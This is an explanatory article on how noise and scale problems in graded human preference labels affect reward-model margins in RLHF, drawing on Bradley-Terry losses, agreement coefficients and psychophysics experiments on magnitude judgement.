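# How reliable are graded human preference labels, and what does their noise do to the margins of a reward model?

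## Degree labels and the training losses that use them

A graded preference label records which of two answers from a language model a person prefers, and by how much. Developers collect these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on human comparisons because nobody can write down a rule that separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any answer a single score. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

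The direction of a preference is which answer the annotator prefers, and the degree label is how much better they judge it to be, in words such as "slightly" or "much". Most developers train on the direction alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual practice as reducing every rating or strength to one chosen and one rejected answer. Some developers also convert the degree label to a number, which helps determine how far apart the reward model scores the two answers.

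### From a choice to a score

Take a prompt and two answers, A and B, to which a reward model gives the scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns those scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert points out. The scores therefore have no natural zero, but they do have a unit, because each extra point of gap multiplies the odds of a preference for A by e, about 2.7.

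That unit can also be read another way. Suppose that the quality of an answer is a random draw, and that the answer with the higher draw wins the comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this gives the Bradley-Terry model when the draws follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of fixed shape. A score gap is then a difference in quality relative to the noise of judgement, so it describes how often A would beat B, not necessarily how much better A is.

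To train the reward model, write Δ for the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

plain loss = −log σ(Δ)

When the model already puts the preferred answer 3 points ahead, the loss is 0.05. When it puts that answer 3 points behind, the loss is 3.05. What moves the scores is the gradient, the rate at which the loss falls as Δ grows, and here it has a simple form: σ(−Δ), the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. The push is strong while the model is wrong and fades as it becomes confident, though it never reaches zero. A single pair, trained on for ever, would drive its two scores apart without limit. In practice other comparisons pull the other way, and training ends early. (Developers usually stop after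 one pass through the data, Lambert notes, because more passes overfit.)

### The wording of two scales

The plain loss does not depend on the degree of preference, but annotators often supply it through graded paired comparisons, in which they judge which of two items is better and by how much, on an ordered scale.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its chat models. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and had to pick one. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option combines a small difference between the answers with the annotator's own uncertainty. An annotator could be unsure even when one answer is far worse, for example when comparing two long proofs, one of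 which has a hidden error.

Nvidia's scale has no such option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered annotators these six choices, which they coded from −3 to 3 with no zero:

- Response 1 is much better than Response 2
- Response 1 is better than Response 2
- Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2
- Response 2 is slightly better than Response 1
- Response 2 is better than Response 1
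- Response 2 is much better than Response 1

A seventh choice, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers deliberately left out a tie option to keep people from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences.

Their guidelines also define the degrees, mostly by the kind of fault that separates the answers. "Slightly better" applies when both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other is not, or when one follows all the instructions and the other follows none. The middle degree covers a clear winner over an answer that is still acceptable, and several mixed cases. In one worked example, the prompt is a request for four ways to increase oxygen emission, with lower-case letters from "d" as list markers. One answer complies.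 The other uses capitals and claims that exercise raises oxygen emission. Under the guidelines, the first answer is "much better".

That case is easy to grade. Differences in presentation are harder, because a difference in clarity or formatting can receive any of the three degrees, depending on whether the annotator finds it minor, plain or major. The examples of the two lower degrees are also so similar that a careful annotator could study both and still not know how to tell the degrees apart. In the "slightly better" example, about photosynthesis, the model justification cites style and some additional facts. In the "better" example, about renewable energy, it cites additional information.

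Three to five annotators labelled most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded the average, so a 3 in the training data may come from two annotators who chose "much better" and one who chose "better". They dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

Other scales differ in length and in whether they allow a tie. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that has no midpoint and so allows no tie. Anthropic reduced the eight-point ratings to binary choices before training.

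### Where the number enters

A designer who keeps the degree can put it inside the logistic function. Touvron and colleagues did this with the stated aim of making the reward model score two answers further apart when they differ more:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Here m is the target margin, the number that the designer assigns to the degree label. Subtracting it shifts the loss curve m points to the right, so the loss at a gap of m is 0.69, the same as the plain loss when the model scores the answers equally. With m = 3, for example, a model that scores the preferred answer 3 points higher still has a loss of 0.69.

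The margin m is only loosely a target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap Δ grows past m, and its gradient with respect to the gap still has a magnitude of 0.5 when the gap equals m. Subtracting m also means that σ can no longer be read as the probability of one of two outcomes. With a gap of 2 and a margin of 3, σ(Δ − m) is 0.27 for the preferred answer and less than 0.01 with the answers swapped, whereas the two values would add up to 1 in the plain model.

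Wang and colleagues tested the margin loss alongside one of their own, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which moves the number outside the logarithm:

scaled loss = −w log σ(Δ)

The weight w multiplies the height of the curve without shifting it. A pair with weight 3 counts as if it occurred three times in the data, which is the paper's own explanation. Unlike a target margin, a weight does not set a size that the gap should reach.

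The paper compares the losses on a pair that annotators labelled "much better" and that the model ranks correctly, but by only 1 point. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. Training on that pair alone could not do this, because every step under the margin loss widens the gap in the right direction. Any harm would have to come through the parameters that the pair shares with other pairs.

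A soft label changes the annotator's choice itself. In place of the statement that A won, the designer writes a probability q that A is the better answer:

soft-label loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

With q = 1, this reduces to the plain loss. With any smaller q, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(q / (1 − q)), so training pushes the model to narrow a gap that is already wider than that. Neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss can push the model to narrow the gap on a single pair.

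### Numbers chosen by hand

In all three formulas, the designer has to pick a number for each degree. Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of target margins on the same four labels. Wang and colleagues used one set of numbers both as margins and as weights.

| Llama 2 label | Large margins | Small margins | HelpSteer2-Preference label | Margin or weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| significantly better | 3 | 1 | much better | 3 |
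| better | 2 | 2/3 | better | 2 |
| slightly better | 1 | 1/3 | slightly better | 1 |
| negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | (no such label) | – |

A designer could just as well choose steeper weights, such as 1, 3 and 10, or soft labels that run from 0.95 for the strongest degree to 0.65 for the weakest. Both sets of numbers are made up for illustration. Where annotators have rated each answer separately, the margin can be the difference between the ratings. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

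Each of these choices implies something about people's preferences. The sequence 1, 2, 3 puts "better" halfway between "slightly better" and "much better", while the weights 1, 3 and 10 make the upper step more than three times the lower one. The size of a target margin also matters, because it is in the same units as the scores. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 means that 95% of choices would favour the better answer, and a gap of 1 means 73%. Meta's large and small sets assign gaps of 3 and 1, respectively, to the same label, "significantly better". Soft labels also imply score gaps, with the lowest loss at a gap of 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and 0.62 for a label of 0.65.

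### One pair, worked through

In the earlier example of the two lists about oxygen, suppose the annotator ticks "much better" and the reward model currently gives the good list 4.1 and the bad one 2.1. The model ranks them correctly, with a gap of 2. Under the plain loss, the gradient has size σ(−2) = 0.12, so this pair has little further effect on the model. Under the margin loss with m = 3, the gradient has size σ(3 − 2) = 0.73, about six times as large. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap, both for this pair and for one with the same gap but the label "slightly better".

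| Loss | Number for "much better" | Push | Number for "slightly better" | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 0.12 | none | 0.12 |
| Large target margins | 3 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Small target margins | 1 | 0.27 | 1/3 | 0.16 |
| Scaled, weights 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Scaled, weights 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Soft label | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.65 | −0.23 |

The ratio between the two pushes in a row probably matters more than their absolute size, because Meta and Nvidia both trained with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels any constant factor in the gradients. By that measure, the strong label has 2.7 times the influence of the slight one with the large margins, 1.7 times with the small margins, and 10 times with the steep weights. The entry for the soft label of 0.65 is negative because a gap of 2 is wider than that label's target, so training moves the two scores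 closer together.

This example contains three quantities that are easy to confuse. A person gave the degree label, "much better". A designer who has probably never seen the pair chose the target margin, 3. The fitted margin, 2, is the difference between the scores that the reward model actually gives, and it depends on every other comparison in the data and on when training stopped. The fitted margin need not be on the scale the designer had in mind. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, trained with the scaled loss and then extrapolated, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard set of test answers.

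Suppose the same annotator sees the two lists again a month later and ticks "better". The direction of the preference is the same, so the plain loss does not change, but the target margin drops from 3 to 2 and the push on the pair drops from 0.73 to 0.50. If annotators seldom change their labels like this, the margin reflects a real difference between the answers. But if they often do, or if one person's "much" is another's "slightly", some of what the reward model learns about distance depends on who labelled the pair and when. Training experiments can show whether these losses produce better reward models, but the first question is whether a degree label carries enough stable information to justify the number a designer assigns to it.

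## What measurement theory requires of a degree of preference

Psychologists can measure abilities, fears and attitudes only through what people say or do, so they have long had to decide when an answer justifies a number. They developed classical test theory to estimate how much of a set of scores is random error, and representational measurement theory to determine whether the distances between scores are meaningful. A designer can treat degree labels as margins only if they have little random error and meaningful distances, and one doesn't guarantee the other.

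### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how measurement error weakens correlations, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts. The theory splits every observed score x into a true score t and an error e:

x = t + e

The true score is the average that endless repetitions of the same measurement would give. Revelle illustrates this in *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* with students who report their age after flipping a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers is usually close to the real age.

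If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the part that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = var(t) / var(x)

Suppose degree labels coded 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.64, and half of that variance would recur if the same people labelled the same pairs again. The reliability is then 0.5, which is also the expected correlation between the two rounds of labelling. Each round correlates with the true scores at the square root of 0.5, or 0.71.

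"True score" is a misleading name, because the long-run average can be wrong. An annotator might judge by length alone, preferring the longer answer and marking it "much better" if it is at least twice as long and "slightly better" otherwise. She would give the same labels next month, so her reliability would be 1, but her labels may be close to worthless as a record of which answer is more helpful. They lack validity, the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Neither asking her again nor hiring more annotators with the same habit would reveal the problem.

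Agreement is also different from reliability. Revelle recounts how the British astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their measurements did not match. Astronomers later found that observers differ by fairly consistent amounts, which they called the personal equation and could remove by calculation, so Kinnebrook may have been as reliable as Maskelyne. Likewise, if one annotator ticks "better" wherever a colleague ticks "slightly better", and "much better" wherever the colleague ticks "better", the two never agree but rank the differences identically.

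Reliability also depends on which items people judge. In Revelle's example, a psychometrics exam separates first-year graduate students poorly because they all know about the same amount. If some undergraduates who have never taken statistics and some professional psychometricians also take the exam, its reliability rises sharply, though it is no better at telling the graduate students apart. Similarly, a preference dataset that mixes obvious cases with near-ties will have more reliable labels than the near-ties alone, even if the annotators' errors are the same size throughout.

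Reliability also depends on what a researcher repeats. Revelle reports four mood measures with an average internal consistency of 0.84 at a single sitting, but their scores correlated only 0.50 on average with scores taken 30 minutes later. People's moods may have changed in half an hour, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show a fault in the questionnaire. A changed preference label could likewise reflect a real change in preference or an error in measurement. High agreement between annotators doesn't establish test-retest reliability.

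### Coefficients of agreement

The share of items on which two people agree is easy to compute and hard to interpret. Bland, in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, discusses a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, where pairs of observers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two observers who each called 80% of cases appropriate, entirely at random, would already agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes that head start:

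κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of his medical statistics textbook, Bland takes 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who said whether they had ever smoked, once in a questionnaire and once in an interview. Their two answers matched in 86 cases, or 91%, against 57% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.80. (A child who had smoked and denied it both times counts towards that agreement.)

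Plain kappa treats all mismatches equally, so a mismatch between "better" and "much better" counts as much as a reversed preference. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) allowed partial credit. In the notation of Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, each combination of labels gets a weight between 0 and 1, and weighted averages replace p_o and p_e in the formula. Many researchers use quadratic weights, which make the penalty grow with the square of the distance between two labels.

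The table below is an invented example in which two annotators label the same 80 pairs on a four-point scale, coded 2, 1, −1 and −2 from left to right. Rows are the first annotator's labels and columns the second's.

| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A slightly better | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B slightly better | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
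| B much better | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

They choose the same label for 36 pairs, so p_o is 0.45. Each uses every label 20 times, so p_e is 0.25, and the unweighted kappa is 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.27. For the quadratic weighted kappa, the average squared distance between the two codes is 1.4, compared with 5.0 expected by chance, which gives 1 − 1.4 / 5.0 = 0.72.

These annotators have a weighted kappa of 0.72, but their agreement on the degree of preference is no better than chance. On the 72 pairs where they prefer the same answer, they choose the same degree 36 times, which is the half expected by chance. Kappa is 0.80 for direction alone and zero for degree, given the same direction. The weighted coefficient is high because a reversal adds between 4 and 16 points of squared distance, while a slip in degree adds 1. Anyone who reports weighted kappa on a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much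 better" therefore needs a separate figure for degree within a direction.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement in the same way:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be computed with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits datasets where each person sees only some of the pairs. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared distances, alpha for the table is also 0.72, and it has the same limitation. The handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* extends alpha, kappa and several related coefficients to ordered and numerical ratings.

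The intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It has several versions because researchers disagree about what counts as error. In Revelle's demonstration, one judge rates six people 1 to 6 and another rates the same people 6 to 11, in the same order. The correlation is −0.28 if the difference in level counts as error, and 1.00 if each judge's average is subtracted first. Target margins call for the stricter version, which counts differences in level as error, because the margin loss uses each label as given. An annotator's tendency to tick "much better" too generously is then an error, unless the developer corrects for it person by person.

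### What a reliability figure implies

Four results turn a reliability into a prediction. The oldest is Spearman's attenuation formula, which gives the correlation a researcher will observe between two noisy measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.54. The formula also caps the observed correlation. Even a reward model whose score gaps matched the true degrees perfectly would correlate only 0.71 with labels of reliability 0.5, so a low correlation may be due to noise in the labels.

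Dividing by the square root of the reliability undoes the attenuation. Spearman (1910) thought this correction essential because, he argued, a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on the efficiency of the measurement as on the things measured. But the correction needs a good estimate of reliability. If someone estimated the reliability in the example as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.03, which is impossible.

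The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n annotators, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.4, the average of three annotators' labels has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has 0.77. Reaching 0.9 takes 14 annotators. These gains depend on the annotators' errors being independent, because averaging does not remove a mistake that every annotator makes. The formula also requires the developer to average all the labels, or at least to choose among them without looking at their values. In the Nvidia dataset described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another. Where a pair had more than three labels, the agreement among those three partly reflects the selection, so putting it into the formula would overstate the reliability.

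The third result is usually credited to the American psychologist Truman Kelley. It gives the best linear estimate of a true score from a single observed one:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

Suppose a designer codes degrees of preference from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), and the labels have a mean of 1.8 and a reliability of 0.5. Shrinking the labels toward the mean gives estimates of 2.4 for "much better" and 1.4 for "slightly better", which reduces the ratio between them from 3 to 1.7. The estimates are also imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the typical error in a single label is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.5) = 0.57, more than half a step on the scale.

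As a side effect of shrinkage, pairs that annotators first call "much better" will tend to get a lower degree when relabelled, and pairs first called "slightly better" a higher one, even if nobody has changed their mind. This shift is easy to misread. Revelle mentions the flight instructors who noticed that trainees did worse after praise and better after punishment. The trainees would have done so anyway, since an unusually good or bad flight tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

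The last formula concerns margins that a designer gets by subtracting one rating from another, as in Lambert's example of a 5 and a 2. For two ratings with equal variances it reads:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, their difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The reliability drops because subtraction adds the error variances but cancels whatever the two true scores have in common. If each rating has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is true and 0.2 is error, the difference has 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of error variance and 1.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of true variance, so 0.6 of its total variance of 1.0 is reliable. If the ratings correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33.

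Two answers to one prompt could easily correlate that strongly, because an easy prompt tends to get two good answers and a hard one two poor answers. However, the formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. When one person rates both answers in a row, a lenient mood raises both ratings and cancels out in the subtraction, so the formula probably understates the reliability of the difference. It fits better when different people rate the two answers.

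### Order and distance

The shrinkage and difference formulas both do arithmetic on the codes 1, 2 and 3, which treats the steps between them as equal. Reliability can't establish that they are, because an annotator who repeats every label perfectly may still use steps of very different sizes.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers record only order. Any increasing relabelling works equally well, so 1, 3 and 10 would represent "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as faithfully as 1, 2 and 3. Luce and Narens (1981) call such scales "far too weak" to be useful for measurement, because quantities such as derivatives change with the choice of numbers. The gradient of a training loss is a derivative, so it has the same problem. In the earlier worked example, the scaled loss pushed the "much better" pair with a force of 0.36 under one set of codes and 1.19 under the other.

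An interval scale also fixes the relative sizes of differences, leaving only the zero point and the unit to convention, as with temperature in Celsius. If answer quality has such a scale, and each label marks a fixed distance on it, the distances for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" might be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, in which case margins of 1, 3 and 10 would be wrong. The scale still wouldn't determine the overall size of the margins. Meta's small target margins are its large ones divided by three, so the two sets describe the same distances in different units. An interval scale therefore gives a designer no basis for choosing between them, although their effects in the margin loss are very different.

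Additivity gives differences their meaning. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. A reward model always follows this rule because it gives each answer a single score, and the gaps are differences between those scores. People's labels can break the rule even when their ranking is consistent. Suppose an annotator calls A "slightly better" than B, B "slightly better" than C, and A "much better" than C. The widest pair gets the strongest label, so the order is consistent. But if "slightly better" is coded as a gap of 1 and "much better" as a gap of 3, no three scores can match all the labels. The closest fit by least squares has gaps of 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67.

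Recoding "much better" as 2 would repair that case, so testing whether labels add up means checking whether one set of numbers works for every triple. A few triples that don't fit can't settle this, because labels are coarse. If "slightly better" covers any gap from 0.5 to 1.5, two slight steps can total anywhere from 1 to 3.

The wording of a scale can add to the problem. If twenty answers are equally correct and equally faithful to the instructions, but each is a little better written than the next, then on a literal reading of Nvidia's rule for "slightly better", the first is slightly better than both the second and the twentieth. Nineteen slight differences then add up to one slight difference. Annotators can avoid this by calling the difference in clarity major, but then the degree depends on which clause they apply.

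### Getting distances out of comparisons

Measurement theorists found a way to test for distances without assuming any numbers. They ask people only to order the gaps between items, for example by judging whether A is ahead of B by more than C is ahead of D.

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, imagined using trades to compare differences in utility. A woman who owns no household appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She may swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she takes the waffle iron, she presumably prefers it to the toaster by at least as much as she prefers the blender to the waxer. A long enough series of such offers would compare every difference with every other.

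*Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971), the standard treatment, lists the conditions these comparisons must meet. The gaps must form a consistent ranking and satisfy monotonicity, which is additivity stated without numbers. If the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from E to F, then the gap from A to C must be larger than the gap from D to F. Given some further technical conditions, a theorem guarantees that there are scores whose differences reproduce the whole ranking of gaps. These scores are unique except for their zero and their unit. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the general aim as recoding observations into familiar mathematical structures in a reasonably unique way.

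The Bradley-Terry model also produces an interval scale, but it derives distances from how often people choose A over B. It has its own additivity condition. If A beats B in 73% of choices and B beats C in 73%, each gap is 1 in log-odds, so A should beat C in 88%. The textbook chapter *Basic Measurement Theory* classes systems of this kind as derived measurement and difference systems as fundamental measurement. Even if both conditions held for the same answers, the two scales need not match. For example, everyone might prefer one answer to another because of a single missing comma, which would make the gap huge in choice frequency but tiny in judged degree. A target margin converts judged degree into the units of choice frequency, and neither theory provides a rule for that conversion.

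### How people fare on the tests

Most researchers who treat ratings as numbers never check whether the attribute being rated is quantitative. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, complained that psychometrics assumes psychological attributes are quantitative, and that he knew of no research programme for testing this assumption. He was criticising the measurement of abilities, traits and attitudes by psychological tests. There are some direct tests of the assumption for individual people's ratings of how strongly they feel.

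*Empirical Tests of Scale Type for Individual Ratings* (Westermann, 1985) reports eight studies on 114 psychology students. In one, participants rated their fear of 160 things or situations from 0 to 100 and were told to make equal differences in number stand for equal differences in fear. Westermann then took two pairs of items with the same numerical difference, one pair higher on the scale, and asked which difference felt larger. If the spacing is even, people should pick the higher pair about half the time. He also tested monotonicity and checked whether larger numerical differences felt larger.

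About 80% of participants passed the test of equal spacing, more than 70% the check on larger differences and 67% the test of monotonicity. Only 54 of the 114, or 47%, passed all three. That probably understates how many had evenly spaced ratings, because Westermann deliberately made the tests strict to avoid accepting false scales. In the first two studies, a participant with perfectly even spacing had a 26% chance of failing the spacing test by chance alone. But each person faced at most five tests of monotonicity, so some may also have passed by chance.

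A more recent experiment with a different method found nearly the same fraction. *Do Likert-type items yield interval-scaled measurements of subjective agreement* reports on 140 people who repeatedly rated how far they agreed with statements from a personality questionnaire. They rated the statements against varying reference points, so their answers expressed differences. The ratings were additive for 51% of the participants.

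The result closest to degree labels comes from *Metric scales for emotion measurement* (Junge and Reisenzein, 2016). Participants made graded paired comparisons on a scale much like those used for language models, but with more degrees. In the first study, 37 students saw every pairing of 12 pleasant pictures and, separately, of 12 disgusting ones, which made 66 pairs in each set. For each pair, they said which picture was more pleasant or disgusting and by how much, in six degrees from "just barely more" to "extremely more", with no option for a tie. The researchers estimated how intense each picture was for each person, then used the estimates to pick test cases for the quadruple axiom. This axiom requires that if A is ahead of B by at least as much as C is ahead of D, then A is ahead of C by at least as much as B is ahead of D. Across three studies of different emotions, most participants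 passed the test.

The same people had also rated the pictures one at a time. Junge and Reisenzein checked whether these single ratings were linearly related to the estimates, allowing for error, among those who passed. For most of these people, they were not. This favours asking for a degree of preference directly over subtracting separate ratings, at least for simple feelings about pictures.

Junge and Reisenzein's study lends less support to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. They never assigned numbers to the labels. Their statistical model used only the order of the labels and estimated the boundaries between them (ordered logit models for preference data work in a similar way). The study also collected 66 comparisons of a dozen pictures from each person, whereas an annotator typically compares just two long answers to a prompt, so there are no sets of three answers for checking whether the degrees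 of preference add up.

All of these experiments tested people one at a time, so even a participant who passed every test had a scale with its own unit. In Revelle's demonstration, two of the judges rank six people in the same order and at even intervals, but one spreads the ratings twice as widely. Either judge alone would supply sound margins. If their ratings are mixed in one dataset, a difference of 2 from the judge with the wider spread means the same as a difference of 1 from the other, and the reward model cannot identify which judge a difference came from.

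## Laboratory experiments on how finely and how evenly people judge magnitude

Degree labels can't be checked against the true difference in quality between two answers, because nobody knows it. Judgements of tones, weights and flashes of light are easier to study, because the experimenter sets the magnitude and can measure the error in each judgement. Psychologists have run such experiments for more than a century and found that people distinguish surprisingly few levels of a magnitude and tend to report too narrow a range. Their judgements also shift with the other items in the set and with the item they judged last.

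### How many levels people can tell apart

In an absolute identification task, a person is given one item at a time from a set that varies in a single respect, such as pitch, and names its place in the set. The psychologist Irwin Pollack had listeners identify tones from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second by number, and told them the right number after each response. They made no mistakes with sets of two or three tones and few with four, but often made mistakes with five or more.

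Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared Pollack's result with others by expressing them all in bits. Perfect identification of N equally likely items conveys log₂ N bits, so 1 bit separates two tones and 3 bits separate eight. As Pollack added tones, the information in his listeners' responses levelled off at about 2.5 bits, as if they could name about six tones without error. Other magnitudes had similar limits:

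| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |

Miller estimated that people can identify an average of 6.5 levels, or 2.6 bits, across all the magnitudes he could find. People with absolute pitch are an exception because they can name 50 or 60 tones, which Miller said he couldn't explain.

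A longer response scale does not raise the limit. In one version of Hake and Garner's pointer experiment, observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they were limited to the positions that could occur. The two versions gave nearly the same result.

The limit remains even when people can easily tell neighbouring items apart in pairs, so poor hearing or eyesight is not the main cause either. Stewart, Brown and Chater asked 120 students to identify 6, 8 or 10 tones in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). Neighbouring tones were about one semitone apart for half of the students and two semitones apart for the rest. With the narrow spacing, the students' answers conveyed 1.26 bits, or 2.4 levels, however many tones there were. Doubling the spacing raised this only to between 1.39 and 1.52 bits, or at most 2.9 levels.

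The same students usually knew which way the pitch had moved but were often wrong about how far. They gave a tone a higher number than the previous one when it was lower, or the reverse, in only 1.2% of responses. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the difference between direction and degree in preference labels. However, the 1.2% is not a reliable forecast of how often annotators get the direction wrong, because different tones were always at least a semitone apart, whereas two answers can be almost equally good.

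Researchers disagree about where the limit arises. Some think perception becomes noisier as the set covers a wider range, while others blame memory or the step from an impression to a response. Stewart and colleagues favour the last explanation, partly because it would explain why such different senses have similar limits. Donald Laming, whose work they review, suggested in 1984 that people can judge an item only as "much less", "less", "equal", "more" or "much more" than the one before. Five equally frequent grades carry 2.3 bits, close to Miller's average. Laming's list closely resembles a graded preference scale, and if he was right, finer grades would add little information. But his idea doesn't explain every finding, such as why people do better at the two ends of a set than in the middle.

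### Why reported differences come out too small

People usually space levels too closely on average, which is a separate error from distinguishing only a few of them. Stevens and Greenbaum, in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966), had ten observers adjust the duration of a light until it seemed to last as long as a noise. The longest noise lasted 17 times as long as the shortest (5 seconds against 0.3), but the longest light setting was only 12 times the shortest. When the observers adjusted the noise to match the light, the longest setting was only 9 times the shortest.

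The same thing happens when people judge with numbers. When observers assigned numbers to noises whose durations differed by a factor of 23, their average numbers differed by a factor of only 15. The researchers then read out numbers and asked for noises of matching length. For the numbers 1 and 40, people produced noises whose durations differed by a factor of only 21. People narrow the range of whichever quantity they control, which Stevens and Greenbaum called the regression effect.

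The effect can be stronger in one person than it is on average. Stevens and Greenbaum describe an observer, K, who judged loudness in two ways. When K assigned numbers to noises, a tenfold increase in sound pressure made a noise about 2.5 times as loud. When K produced noises to match given numbers, the same increase made a noise almost 8 times as loud. The true ratio for K is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from either task alone.

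The British psychologist E. C. Poulton used the name contraction bias for the general pattern, in which people overestimate small magnitudes and underestimate large ones. There are several explanations, and more than one may be right:

- Judgements are noisy, and whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, the best prediction of either from the other covers a narrower range.
- Some observers are cautious and avoid extreme responses. (Questionnaire researchers study such habits as personal styles of using a scale.)
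- Memory fades. Observers who matched brightness to loudness showed a somewhat smaller effect when they could see the light and hear the noise whenever they liked.
- The response scale may have ends. If a true "much better" is the top label, every mistake about it goes downwards.

Random errors can compress the range of labels even when annotators aren't cautious, because errors at the ends of the scale can only go inward. Suppose three degrees are coded as 1, 2 and 3, and an annotator is one step too high 20% of the time and one step too low 20% of the time, except where the scale has no further step. The average label is then 2.8 for a true 3 and 1.2 for a true 1, so a true range of 2 shrinks to 1.6.

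Narrowing can also be sensible. Someone who remembers a magnitude poorly will make smaller errors on average by moving the estimate towards the middle of the set, for the same reason that Kelley's formula shrinks an unreliable score towards the mean. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea built this idea into their category adjustment model, which treats a judgement as a weighted average of an imperfect memory and the mean of the items seen. In 2000 they reported three experiments that supported the model.

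*On the Category Adjustment Model* describes an attempt to replicate the third of these experiments, using single judgements where the original analysis used averages. Averaging over many random sequences would make a pull towards the last few items look like a pull towards the overall mean. An older experiment, cited by Stevens and Greenbaum, also limits what the model can explain. Each observer made only one match, and the regression effect still appeared in the group's results. Those observers had no earlier items from which to learn a mean, although they may have arrived with some expectation.

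### A worked case of compression

Suppose three pairs of answers have true quality differences of 1, 2 and 4, and an annotator rates the differences as 1, 1.5 and 2. This is response compression, the tendency of ratings to span a narrower range than the differences they are meant to measure.

| | True differences | Reported differences |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Order | third pair widest, first narrowest | the same |
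| Widest divided by narrowest | 4 | 2 |
| Upper step divided by lower step | 2 | 1 |

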